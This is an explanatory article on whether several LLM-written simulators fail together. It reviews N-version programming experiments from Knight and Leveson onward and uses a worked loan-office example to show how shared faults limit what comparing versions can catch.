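# Do AI-written simulators share the same errors? What comparing them can and cannot catch

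## What is compared when several AI-written simulators answer the same question?

A simulator is a program that takes the state and rules of a process and computes what happens next, including under changes that were never made. Planners use simulators to try out a new staff rota or a bigger warehouse before paying for it. Until recently, people had to write each one by hand, which is slow and expensive. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now write one from a description. The code may be wrong, and an easy way to look for errors is to have several models each write a simulator, put the same question to every simulator, and see whether the answers match.

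Suppose a loan office has a document that sets out its rules: the steps an application goes through, which staff handle each step and during what hours, and how a file gets from one step to the next. It also has records of when past applications came in and when they closed. Three language models each use this material to write a simulator, without access to the others' work. Sarah, a past applicant, took exactly one day to fill in the form, like everyone else in the records. The manager asks all three simulators when her application would have closed if she had filled in the form within one second. This is a what-if question, a question about what a process would have done if one stated thing had been changed.

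*Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) examines a real case close to this one, a simulator that a language model had written for a published loan process with 17 activities and six pools of workers. The simulator reproduced every recorded outcome in all four recorded periods used to check it. But its code contained the one-day figure as a constant and never used the recorded durations. Its answer to the question about the one-second form was a full day too late, and so were its answers for other applications waiting for the same staff.

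### Three ways to get a simulator out of a language model

The loan program is code written from a rule document. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) present a system for this kind of job, DEVS-Gen, in *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism*. Its input is a plain-language description of, for example, a warehouse where robots restock shelves and compete for chargers. A language model first plans which components the simulator needs and what messages pass between them, then writes each component's logic and timing. Components can affect one another only through the declared messages, so that a mistake in one does not disrupt the others. The user can then change the number of robots or chargers and run the simulation again.

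Often no document gives the numbers, and the code has to fit observed data. In *G-Sim* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2025), the language model supplies only the structure. For a hospital, it might propose modules for arrivals, beds and discharges, and the links between them. A separate routine searches for the rates and thresholds that bring the simulated output closest to the data. If the fit is poor, the language model receives a written summary of the problem, such as too many intensive-care patients at weekends, and proposes a revised structure. Different runs can produce different structures. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) prints the winning programs from three runs on a damped oscillator (a swing that dies away), and each program uses a different damping law.

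For machines, engineers often prefer a modelling language, which builds a model from ready-made parts such as springs, coils and gears. Frochte and Schmidt (2026), in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, gave coding agents a description of a device and measurements of its behaviour, and required them to build a model from the component library of Modelica, an open standard language of this type. In their small example of why a good fit is not enough, two parts are linked and move as one, and only one of them has friction. A model with the friction on the wrong part produces the same motion. The mistake shows up when somebody redesigns one of the parts and asks how the new version will move. Sarah's form has the same problem in an office, because the records never varied the thing that the question changes.

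*Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes systems in which a language model produces each next state itself from systems in which it writes code that computes the next state. The two kinds of system go wrong differently. If a neural network gets each step wrong with probability ε, a forecast of t steps stays exact only about (1 − ε)^t of the time, as Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) point out in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*. With a 1% chance of error at each step, roughly 37% of hundred-step forecasts are exact. Code that follows the rules doesn't accumulate errors this way. But Schwoebel and colleagues, several of whom work for the company behind the framework they test, also say that their acceptance tests establish only that a program runs and respects its declared constraints. A program can do both while following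 a wrong rule, and it will then repeat the same error every time. Running the faulty loan simulator again on Sarah's question would return the same late date, so a useful second opinion has to come from a different program.

### Why anyone would compare them

When a manager, or an AI agent acting for the manager, wants to test a plan in simulation before carrying it out, nobody has the correct answer yet. Sarah took one day, for example, and no record exists of what would have happened if she had taken two. The usual test is a history check, which runs the simulator on past inputs and compares the results with recorded outcomes. It cannot test the effects of inputs that never varied, and Holt and colleagues note that the extreme disruptions people most want to ask about rarely appear in data. Comparing simulators requires no correct answers, only a few more programs, which language models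 can write with little effort. Programmers already do something similar with ordinary generated code. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes disagreement among several sampled outputs as a common way to estimate uncertainty when no reference program or complete set of tests exists.

### The vocabulary

The idea is much older than language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program for the same job. A computer then runs all the programs on the same input and compares their outputs to decide what to do. The teams all work from the same document, called the specification (here, the loan office's rules), and each program is called a version. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) replaces the human teams with coding agents. The agent is then the generator, meaning the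 language model that writes a version and any tools it uses.

A fault is a mistake in a program's code, and a failure is a wrong output that a fault causes on a particular input. In the loan simulator, the hard-coded day is a fault, and the late date for Sarah is a failure. The same fault causes no failure on past applications, because every past applicant did take a day. Some what-if questions also leave a fault hidden, because the change they describe has no effect. For example, if a technician who had no part in an application is away for a morning, the application closes when it would have anyway. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues deliberately made 24 of their 120 loan questions like this, and a program that reproduces history without applying any changes gets all 24 right.

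If two or more versions fail on the same input, that is a coincident failure, whether or not their wrong outputs are identical.

Counting failures requires an oracle, a trusted source of correct answers. Sometimes one already exists. In *SimulatorCoder*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models write simulators of AI chips and could score them against an established, hand-written simulator. For the loan process, Abdul-Muumin and colleagues had to make their own oracle. They wrote out the rules exactly, built a reference program from them, obtained a second program from the written rules alone, and checked that the two gave the same results on 566 scenarios. The oracle therefore also depends on comparing versions. Models from the Claude family helped write the reference program and wrote both the second program and many of the simulators under test. The researchers acknowledge that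 their scoring could not reveal a misreading common to all of them.

Deciding whether two answers are the same also takes some care. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues allow a difference of one second or one item. Rounding can make two sound programs differ in the last decimal places. Random draws are a worse problem. Many simulators use them to decide, for example, whether an application goes back for more documents. Starting both programs from the same random seed does not help much, because if one question removes an application from the queue, every later application receives a different draw. The remedy is to fix each draw in advance for a particular application at a particular step, and give all versions the same list. Even then, two versions can disagree without either containing a fault because, as Chen and colleagues observe, a loosely worded specification may allow several valid simulators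 that behave differently in unusual cases.

### Alarm and vote

The loan office can use the comparison as an alarm, stopping the process whenever the versions disagree so that a person can investigate. Or it can take a majority vote, accept the output that more than half of the versions give, and continue.

Both uses have a history in engineering. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) described two alarms then in service. On the Airbus A310, two programs on separate processors controlled the wing's slats and flaps, and the system disconnected after a delay if their outputs differed by more than a set threshold. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signal control and turned the signals red whenever the results differed. Such an alarm makes sense only where stopping is safe. The A310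 had backup procedures for flying without the system, a train can wait at a red light, and a loan office can usually wait too. A process that cannot stop can use a vote instead, which at least produces an output.

An alarm needs two versions; a useful vote needs three. With three, and supposing that the right answer for Sarah is Wednesday, these are the patterns that can occur:

| What happened | Example answers | Alarm | Majority vote |
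|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Wed, Wed, Wed | silent | Wednesday, right |
| One wrong | Wed, Wed, Thu | rings | Wednesday, right |
| Two wrong, different answers | Wed, Thu, Fri | rings | no majority |
| Two wrong, same answer | Wed, Thu, Thu | rings | Thursday, wrong |
| All wrong, all different | Tue, Thu, Fri | rings | no majority |
| All wrong, two the same | Thu, Thu, Fri | rings | Thursday, wrong |
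| All wrong, same answer | Thu, Thu, Thu | silent | Thursday, wrong |

The alarm goes off whenever the versions give different answers, even if all of them are wrong. It misses only the last row, where they all give the same wrong answer. The vote also fails when two versions share a wrong answer, because they outvote the one that was right. However, the alarm also goes off in the second row, where the vote would have resolved the disagreement without one.

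The manager cannot tell the first row from the last, because both show three matching answers, and further comparison of these three programs will not distinguish them. The last row is plausible, since all three generators read a document in which the form takes one day, and all three might write that duration into the code as a constant. On another question about the same loan process, Abdul-Muumin and colleagues found that six separately built programs all gave the same wrong answer, the recorded closing time.

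### The assumption underneath

How often the last row occurs depends on whether the versions fail independently, meaning that their failures coincide only as often as expected by chance from their separate failure rates. If failures are independent, learning that the first loan simulator is wrong about Sarah does not make it more likely that the second is wrong about her too.

People like this assumption because it implies that three mediocre programs can together be as reliable as one excellent program, without anyone having to find out a single correct answer. Suppose three versions are each wrong on 5% of questions. If they fail independently, all three are wrong together with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about once in 8,000 questions, and comparing them would still flag some of those cases because the wrong answers differ. A single simulator of the same quality would be wrong on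 400 of the 8,000.

In the 1980s, working out correct outputs by hand was expensive, so some engineers proposed writing two versions of a safety-critical program, running both on many test cases, and accepting an output as correct if the two agreed. According to Knight and Leveson, one author even suggested buying the software by mail order from hobbyists. Knight and Leveson suspected that people solving a hard problem tend to make mistakes in the same places, such as boundary conditions, even when they work independently. The existing evidence could not settle the question. In two of the earlier experiments, the researchers had counted any output on which both versions agreed as correct, so they could not detect an error that both versions shared.

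## Did programs written by separate human teams fail independently?

To detect errors that all the versions shared, an experiment needed correct answers from a source other than the versions. Knight and Leveson ran such an experiment with 27 students at two universities, nine in Virginia and eighteen in Irvine, California. They asked each student to write the same program from the same specification. The task, the Launch Interceptor Program, came from an aerospace company. The program reads up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane and checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then determines whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile.

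The students wrote in Pascal and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification because an earlier experiment with the same task had run into ambiguities. Each student received 15 worked examples, and each finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. The cases were different for every program, because a shared set could have filtered the same faults out of all of them. The researchers also supplied a routine for comparing decimal numbers, so that harmless rounding differences would not count as failures.

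All 27 versions then ran on the same one million random inputs. For each input, a version had to produce the launch decision and 240 intermediate results, all yes-or-no. Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if the version crashed or if any of the 241 results differed from those of the oracle, a 28th program that had already run several million test cases. They estimated that if unusual radar events occur every ten minutes, a million of them correspond to about twenty years of service.

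### Ten times more coincidences than chance predicts

The individual versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on 702 of the million inputs. The worst failed on 9,656, accounting for more than half of all the failures in the experiment. But at least two versions failed on each of 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight failed.

Some coincidences would occur even if the failures were independent. To work out how many, let p₁ be the failure rate of the first version, p₂ that of the second, and so on. Under independence, the chance that no version fails on a given input is

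P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

A similar sum gives P₁, the chance that exactly one program fails. The chance of a coincident failure, in which two or more programs fail together, is P = 1 − P₀ − P₁, and multiplying it by a million gives the expected count. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code, puts that count at 127. The students' programs produced about ten times as many.

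Knight and Leveson's test statistic measures the gap in standard deviations. With K coincident failures in n inputs, it is

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)).

A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. They got 100.51.

Programs from the two universities often failed on the same inputs, so students having attended the same lectures doesn't fully explain the shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with other programs.

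### Which mistakes recurred

The million inputs exposed 45 faults. Many were slips found in only one program. In one case, a programmer passed the wrong coordinate to a function, a one-letter error that caused 1,297 failures. But by Knight and Leveson's preliminary count, about half the faults involved two or more programs, and most of these were subtler.

Four programmers compared two angles by comparing their cosines. This is mathematically correct, but rounding makes it go wrong in borderline cases. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures per program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Even a shared misconception, then, doesn't always make programs fail together often.

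The other shared mistake that Knight and Leveson describe concerned three points on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two lie either in the same direction, 0 degrees apart, or in opposite directions, 180 degrees apart. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one program failed 231 tests and another failed 37, all of them among the 231. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake, because the programmers had misunderstood geometry or numerical analysis, which a clearer specification would not have taught them.

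*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) confirmed that programmers sometimes made equivalent logical errors, which suggests that some parts of the problem were harder than others. A less expected finding was that apparently different errors, sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs, caused failures on the same inputs. Brilliant and colleagues attribute this to certain special inputs that cause trouble in several parts of a solution at once.

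For example, suppose three radar points lie almost exactly in a line. One program might miscalculate the angle they form, while another might get the angle right but miscalculate the circle that passes through them. The faults are different, but the same input triggers both. In the loan office, an application that arrives one minute before closing could have the same effect. One simulator might get the staff hours wrong and another the order of the queue, so both would be wrong about that application even though a reviewer would find no mistake common to both programs.

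### The dispute over method

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had proposed N-version programming with Liming Chen, believed the experiment had not tested the method properly. Knight and Leveson quote his and his former students' objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics objected that Knight and Leveson's experiment was a class project in which each student worked alone from a six-page specification, with no required development standard. They also considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for software on which lives depend. Avizienis's group had meanwhile run its own study. Six paid two-person teams each wrote a flight-control program in a different language from a 64-page specification. Of the 82 faults that the group removed before accepting the programs, only one pair was identical. Later testing exposed five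 more faults, including another identical pair. Avizienis and his colleague Michael Lyu presented these results as different from Knight and Leveson's.

Knight and Leveson replied that different faults can cause failures on the same input, so counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail independently. They could find no sign that the UCLA group had tested this. They also rejected the charge of poor quality. The average program had failed on 27% of its inputs in an earlier UCLA experiment with published figures, against 0.07% in theirs, although they conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been deliberately hard. They thought the long specification left the teams little room to write different programs, because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results.

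Knight and Leveson were right on the main point. Avizienis may have been right that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, but his conjecture needed experimental support, which the six-language study did not provide.

One objection deserves more weight than Knight and Leveson gave it. Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, complained that they counted a joint failure even when the wrong outputs differed. They answered that a system which produces no usable output has also failed. That is a fair answer for a vote in an aircraft, which has to keep flying, but if the comparison is only meant to raise an alarm, two different wrong answers would set it off. The 1,255 coincident failures are therefore an upper limit on the inputs where an alarm could have missed an error. The true number may not be much lower. Each of the 241 results is a yes or a no, so two programs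 that are wrong about the same result must agree on it. When Knight and Leveson repeated the voting separately for each result, they got the same outcome.

### The same aircraft task, seventeen years apart

A larger experiment began in 1985, when NASA's Langley Research Center sponsored 20 two-person teams of graduate students at four universities. Each team wrote a program to calculate the acceleration of an aircraft or spacecraft from eight sensors, some of which might have failed. The researchers included Knight and John Kelly, a former student of Avizienis who had criticized the earlier experiment. The development method was closely related to UCLA's, and the programs went through more than 1,000 test cases before the final run. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reported that the programs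 still failed together more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

In 2002, 34 teams of four undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote programs for the same task, this time in C and from a corrected specification. Cai, Lyu and Vouk ran the programs on 100,000 random inputs and found only 57 coincident failures, as they reported in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005). By then, Lyu was also on this side of the argument.

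| | Knight and Leveson | Eckhardt and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| Random inputs | 1,000,000 | 920,746 | 100,000 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 7 | 30 |
| Coincident failures | 1,255 | about 21,500 | 57 |
| Failures of an average version, per million inputs | 702 | about 6,000 | about 1,400 |
| Failures of an average three-version vote, per million inputs | 37 | about 200 | 3 |

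The last row counts a vote as failed whenever at least two of its three versions fail. Its Hong Kong figure differs from Cai and colleagues' because they divided the 57 coincident failures by the 5,984 possible groups of three, although each pair of versions belongs to 32 of those groups. Counting all 32 makes the average vote about 450 times as reliable as the average version, whereas Cai and colleagues claimed an improvement of 900 to 20,000 times. They also put the NASA failure rate at nearly 7%, ten times the figure in the table. That rate seems inconsistent with the roughly 100,000 failures they report for the same programs.

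The Hong Kong teams' programs had slightly fewer coincident failures in total than the 63 or so expected by chance, according to Knight and Leveson's formula applied to the published failure counts. But individual pairs differed widely from what chance would produce. One pair failed together on 25 inputs, when eight would be expected. Another pair never failed together, when 17 coincidences would be expected, because different combinations of sensor trouble set off their faults. Since only four versions failed at all, the near match in the total is weak evidence that programs in general fail independently.

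All 57 coincident failures involved one program, version 34, which Cai and colleagues judged the worst of the set. Its programmers had typed in an intermediate result to suit one test case instead of computing it, much as the loan simulator in the previous section contained the one-day figure.

The development records are less reassuring. Thirteen of the 34 teams set the display mode wrongly, although this was one of the easier parts of the job. Four teams forgot to cut the sensor readings to 12 bits, a mistake eleven NASA teams had made seventeen years earlier. So teams on two continents, using two programming languages, did make the same errors, but about 1,200 acceptance tests removed most of them before the final count. Cai and colleagues also credit the corrected specification and better teaching.

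*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes a similar pattern in another analysis of twenty programs. Of 61 distinct faults, seven (under 12%) were positively correlated with others. Most of the seven were trivial mistakes that proper testing would easily find, and ambiguities in the specification caused the two difficult ones.

But tests like these need correct answers, and the loan office has those only for past applications, not for Sarah's one-second form. The low Hong Kong count comes from programs that had already been thoroughly screened against known answers, and simulators without that screening could easily do worse.

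Results from a few dozen programs also depend heavily on chance. In Knight and Leveson's experiment a single program caused half the failures, and without version 34 the Hong Kong count would have been zero. Programming contests provide much larger samples. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) analysed 36,123 programs written to one specification, using the probability theories of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller, which the next section explains. The programs came from a website that invites people all over the world to submit solutions and checks them automatically. Van der Meulen's doctoral thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), drew on more than 2.5 million programs for over 1,500 such problems. With that many problems, a researcher can test whether a pattern holds across tasks, which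 is impossible with a single radar or sensor problem. Contests are less controlled, however, because contestants can try again after a "Wrong Answer" verdict and nobody keeps them apart as Knight and Leveson kept their students apart.

### Several dependent versions or one good one

Les Hatton argued in 1997 that versions which fail together more often than chance predicts can still give worthwhile gains in practice. Ron and colleagues took this conclusion as the starting point for their own reliability test. A buyer then has to decide whether the money for a second version would do more good if spent on improving one version.

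Knight and Leveson's tables support Hatton on the size of the gain. The average version failed on 702 of the million inputs, while two versions picked at random both failed on about 13 on average. Comparing the two would therefore have exposed roughly 98% of the failures of either one. If failures had been independent, the average for both failing would have been 0.4, so assuming independence would have underestimated the missed errors more than thirtyfold. (This ratio is larger than the tenfold excess above because an input on which eight versions fail counts for 28 pairs.) A vote among three versions did less well but still failed about one-nineteenth as often as a single version.

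However, six of the 27 programs never failed, so any one of them alone would have done at least as well as a vote. The students who wrote them could hardly have known this, though. When Knight and Leveson asked the students to estimate the reliability of their own programs, the estimates ranged from 75% to 100%, and most were too low. Identifying the best programs took a million inputs and an oracle, and anyone with an oracle for every question would not need to compare versions.

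A gain of this size is not enough for the most dangerous uses. American aviation rules in effect require critical systems on airliners to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level. Knight and Leveson took a similar view, though they objected only to relying on several versions for extreme reliability without evidence. A loan office has far lower standards to meet, so catching most errors may be good enough.

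### What other checks catch

Tests, reviews and checks built into the code also find errors, so the value of comparing programs depends on whether it finds different ones. Timothy Shimeall and Nancy Leveson studied this with eight versions of one program. They compared voting with several other methods, including testing and reading the code, and concluded in 1991 that none of the methods made any other redundant. Citing an earlier report of the study, Knight and Leveson say that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind the coincident failures. They suggest that if an unusual case does not occur to the programmers, it may not occur to the people who write the tests either. Testing may therefore miss some of the same faults that comparison misses.

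A self-check is code inside a program that tests whether the program's own intermediate values make sense. In a 1990 study, Leveson, Stephen Cha, Knight and Shimeall asked 24 programmers to add self-checks to existing versions of the launch program. The checks exposed faults that voting among 28 versions had missed across a million inputs, apparently because a check can examine values inside a running program, while voting compares only the final results. But some programmers wrote much better checks than others, badly placed checks let errors through, and many checks reported errors that did not exist.

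The loan simulator shows why the two methods can complement each other. If all three versions contain the one-day constant, comparing them cannot expose it. A check inside any version that compared the form's simulated time with the time stated in the question would find one day instead of the one second the manager had asked for. But somebody would have to think of writing that check, whereas a comparison can expose a mistake that nobody had thought to look for.

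## How much does a shared failure pattern weaken a comparison?

Knight and Leveson's students worked alone, yet their programs failed together about ten times as often as chance predicts. Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation the year before in a NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They showed that keeping programmers apart is not enough to make their programs fail independently, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Their mathematics can also be used to calculate how many errors a comparison will miss.

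### Why failures coincide on hard questions

Suppose a very large number of programmers each write the loan simulator, or one language model writes it a very large number of times. The difficulty of a question x, written θ(x), is the share of these programs that get it wrong. Each program always gives the same answer to x, so chance comes in only because nobody knows which of the possible programs the loan office will end up with.

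Eckhardt and Lee treat writing two versions without contact as picking two programs independently at random from this population. On any single question x, each version fails with probability θ(x), independently of the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)².

But the manager asks many different questions. Let E[θ] be the average difficulty, counting each question as often as it comes up. A random version fails on a random question with probability E[θ], and two versions both fail with probability E[θ²], the average of the squares. An average of squares always equals the square of the average plus the variance, which measures how widely the values are spread:

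P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If failures were independent over the whole range of questions, only the first term would remain. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all the questions are equally difficult. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes coincident failures more common than they would be by chance, even if nobody copied.

Eckhardt and Lee point out that coins would behave the same way. Suppose two coins each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and each condition is equally likely to apply to both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

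### Easy and hard questions at the loan office

The effect can be much larger than that. Suppose 90% of the manager's questions are easy, and versions of the simulator get them wrong 1% of the time. The other 10% are hard, perhaps because they concern applications that arrive just before closing, and versions get those wrong 41% of the time. The average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.05, or 5%. The chance that two versions both fail is

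0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 0.0169.

That is 1.69% of questions, against 0.05² = 0.25% if the failures were independent.

The reason is that a question the first version gets wrong is probably a hard one. Hard questions make up a tenth of the total but account for 82% of the failures, and the second version has a 41% chance of failing on each hard question. Overall, the second version fails on 34% of the questions that the first one gets wrong (0.0169 / 0.05). *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) applies the same reasoning to an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably bad for pumps, so the other is more likely to fail as well.

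In the worst case for a comparison, versions that fail together always give the same wrong answer. The comparison would then miss about a third of the first version's errors, rather than the 5% it would miss if the versions failed independently.

A majority vote of three versions does worse. It fails when at least two of the three fail, which has probability 3θ²(1 − θ) + θ³ on a question of difficulty θ. That is 0.03% on easy questions but 37% on hard ones, hardly better than the 41% of a single version. Over all questions the vote is wrong 3.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% if the versions failed independently, so adding two programs removes only about a quarter of a single version's errors.

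What the manager most wants to know is how far to trust two matching answers. McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, noted that earlier models had treated agreement as if it were correctness, and proposed calculating the probability that an agreed output is correct. In the loan example, two versions are both right on 91.69% of questions and both wrong on 1.69%. The chance that an agreed answer is wrong is therefore

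0.0169 / (0.9169 + 0.0169) = 0.018.

Agreement has reduced the risk of error from 5% to 1.8%, but a manager who assumed the simulators' errors were independent would put it at 0.3%.

### When a large excess over chance does little harm

Judging a comparison by how far coincident failures exceed chance can mislead. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real difficulties, so they made up a plausible set for very reliable software. About 99% of the inputs cause no version to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of versions to fail. The average version fails about once in 5,000 inputs. With these figures, two versions fail together roughly 145 times as often as they would if they failed independently. In the loan example, they fail together only about seven times as often.

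Yet the alarm would work far better on the reliable software. A second version would fail on only about 3% of the inputs that the first gets wrong, because no input is hard enough to make many versions fail. The relevant number for an alarm is E[θ²] / E[θ], the chance that the second version fails when the first has failed. Knight and Leveson's programs showed the same combination of a large excess and few missed errors.

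The excess matters more to someone who needs extreme reliability and has to predict it in advance. Under the difficulties Eckhardt and Lee assumed, a five-version vote fails about a hundred times less often than a single version, while the independence formula predicts more than 100,000 times less often. Getting below one failure in a billion inputs would take seventeen versions, rather than the five the formula predicts.

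### A fault that every version contains

In the loan example, adding versions eventually solves the problem, because each new version is more likely to be right than wrong even on a hard question. This no longer holds if every simulator has the same fault, as might happen with the one-day constant.

Suppose such a fault affects 1% of questions, so θ = 1 for those, and the other 99% are easy or hard in the same proportions as before. The table shows the chance that an answer is wrong when all the versions agree on it.

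| Versions, all agreeing | All questions equally difficult | Easy and hard questions | Easy and hard, plus a universal fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0.00004% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 8 | almost 0 | 0.01% | 1.2% |
| 20 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1.4% |

The last column never falls below 1% because the versions always agree on a wrong answer to the affected questions, and these questions make up at least 1% of all cases of agreement. Beyond eight versions, the risk rises slightly. With twenty versions, at least one will often get a question wrong that the others get right, so unanimous correct answers become rarer while unanimous wrong answers stay equally common.

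A majority vote has a similar floor, which is 1% here. Eckhardt and Lee showed that as the number of versions grows, the vote's failure rate approaches the share of questions that more than half of all possible programs get wrong, plus half the share that exactly half get wrong. The rate can approach this floor slowly. Even without the universal fault, a vote among 21 versions would be wrong on about 2% of the manager's questions.

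Voting raises the failure rate on questions that most programs get wrong. If 60% of programs fail on a question, a single program is wrong 60% of the time, a vote of three is wrong 65% of the time, and a vote of very many is almost always wrong. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a case in which the failure rate was lowest with seven programs and rose when more were added. They also proved that if no more than half of the possible programs fail on any given question, a vote is on average at least as good as a single program.

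Littlewood describes the opposite extreme from independence, where the programs either all get a question right or all get it wrong. Then θ is always 0 or 1, E[θ²] equals E[θ], and a second version adds nothing. A language model that wrote essentially the same program each time would come close to this.

### Two ways of writing programs

Eckhardt and Lee's versions all come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions written in different ways, such as with different programming languages or testing methods. For the loan office, the two ways could be two different language models, A and B. Each has its own difficulty for each question, θA(x) and θB(x), and the same steps as before lead to

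P(both fail) = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the questions that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two versions written in different ways could fail together less often than independence predicts.

To see how, leave model A as it was, wrong on 1% of its easy questions and 41% of its hard ones. Let model B have the same two failure rates, but let a different tenth of the questions be hard for it. Then 80% of questions are easy for both, 10% are hard only for A and 10% are hard only for B. Both fail with probability

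0.8 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.41 = 0.0009.

Both programs fail on 0.09% of questions, about a third of the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent. Two programs from model A would both fail on 1.69%. No individual program has improved, but the alarm now misses fewer than 2% of A's errors.

Real models are unlikely to find entirely different questions hard, because a question about a confusing rule may be hard for any model that reads it. In this example, fewer than one in ten of A's hard questions must also be hard for B for the pair to fail together less often than independent programs would. If half of them are, both programs fail on 0.89% of questions, which is about half the rate for two programs from A but well above the rate expected if failures were independent.

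Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They were more optimistic about the general benefit of mixing methods, because they argued that any two ways of programming will differ somewhat, which makes Eckhardt and Lee's result the most pessimistic case for versions of a given quality. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, measured a negative correlation between some human-written and AI-written programs but described it as rare.

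A second method that fails differently from the first is still a poor check if it fails often. Suppose model B fails on 35% of each kind of question, so its failures are independent of A's. An A program and a B program would both fail on 0.05 × 0.35 = 1.75% of questions, slightly more than two A programs do. The A and B programs would also disagree on more than a third of questions, nearly always because B was wrong.

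With more than two versions, the best mix depends on what the office does with the answers. Littlewood and Miller proved that, other things being equal, the methods should be spread as evenly as possible if the system works whenever at least one version is right. For example, splitting five versions among three models 2–2–1 is better than splitting them 3–1–1. They found no equally simple rule for a vote among three versions, and Littlewood and colleagues warn that mixing methods can make such a vote worse.

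Suppose each of three versions fails on 5% of questions, and each pair fails together on a different 2.5%. A majority vote then fails on 7.5% of questions, more than any single version. An alarm triggered by any disagreement would catch all of these failures, because the third version is always right when the other two are wrong.

### Wrong answers that match

All these calculations treat any two wrong answers as equally bad, whether or not they match. Eckhardt and Lee did this because they had in mind critical systems with no safe state to fall back on. The loan office's alarm misses an error only when both versions give the same wrong answer. If two wrong answers matched only half the time, the alarm in the original example would miss 17% of the first version's errors instead of 34%, and an agreed answer would be wrong 0.9% of the time instead of 1.8%.

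Wrong answers are generally less likely to match when more answers are possible. If there are r possible outputs and all the wrong ones are equally likely, two wrong answers match with probability 1/(r − 1). With 101 possible closing dates, that is 1%. With a yes-or-no question it is 100%, since there is only one wrong answer. Comparing detailed outputs therefore catches more errors. Suppose Sarah's application should close on Wednesday, but one simulator gives the following Monday and another the following Tuesday. Comparing the dates would show that at least one simulator is wrong. If the manager asked only whether the application would close this week, both simulators would return "no" and the error would go unnoticed.

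In practice, some wrong answers are more likely than others. McAllister and colleagues warn that a very conspicuous error can lead many versions to the same wrong output, so that a large set of possible answers behaves like a small one. Sarah's one-second form allows many wrong closing times, but simulators that contain the one-day constant and are otherwise correct will all produce the same one. Asking for more detail makes accidental matches rarer but doesn't prevent matches that have a common cause.

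McAllister and colleagues also found a level of reliability below which agreement counts against an answer. They assumed that versions are equally reliable and fail independently, and that all wrong outputs are equally likely. Under these assumptions, agreement among more versions makes an answer more credible only if each version's probability of being right is above 1/r, where r is the number of possible outputs. For a yes-or-no question, each version must be right more than half the time.

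### Which questions, and which programs

The manager's choice of questions also affects the result. If the share of hard questions rises from 10% to 30%, the answer two versions agree on is wrong 6% of the time instead of 1.8%, even though the programs haven't changed. That error rate is 0.01% on easy questions alone and 33% on hard ones, so the 1.8% average doesn't describe the risk for either kind.

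If the manager asks only hard questions, the two versions fail independently, because those questions are all equally difficult. But independent failures can still be common, and here a third of the answers the versions agree on are wrong.

The one-day constant does no harm on past records, so failure rates measured on those records may be accurate for next month's ordinary applications but far too low for the changes the manager wants to try. A reliable estimate would need the kinds of questions the manager will ask, in roughly the same proportions.

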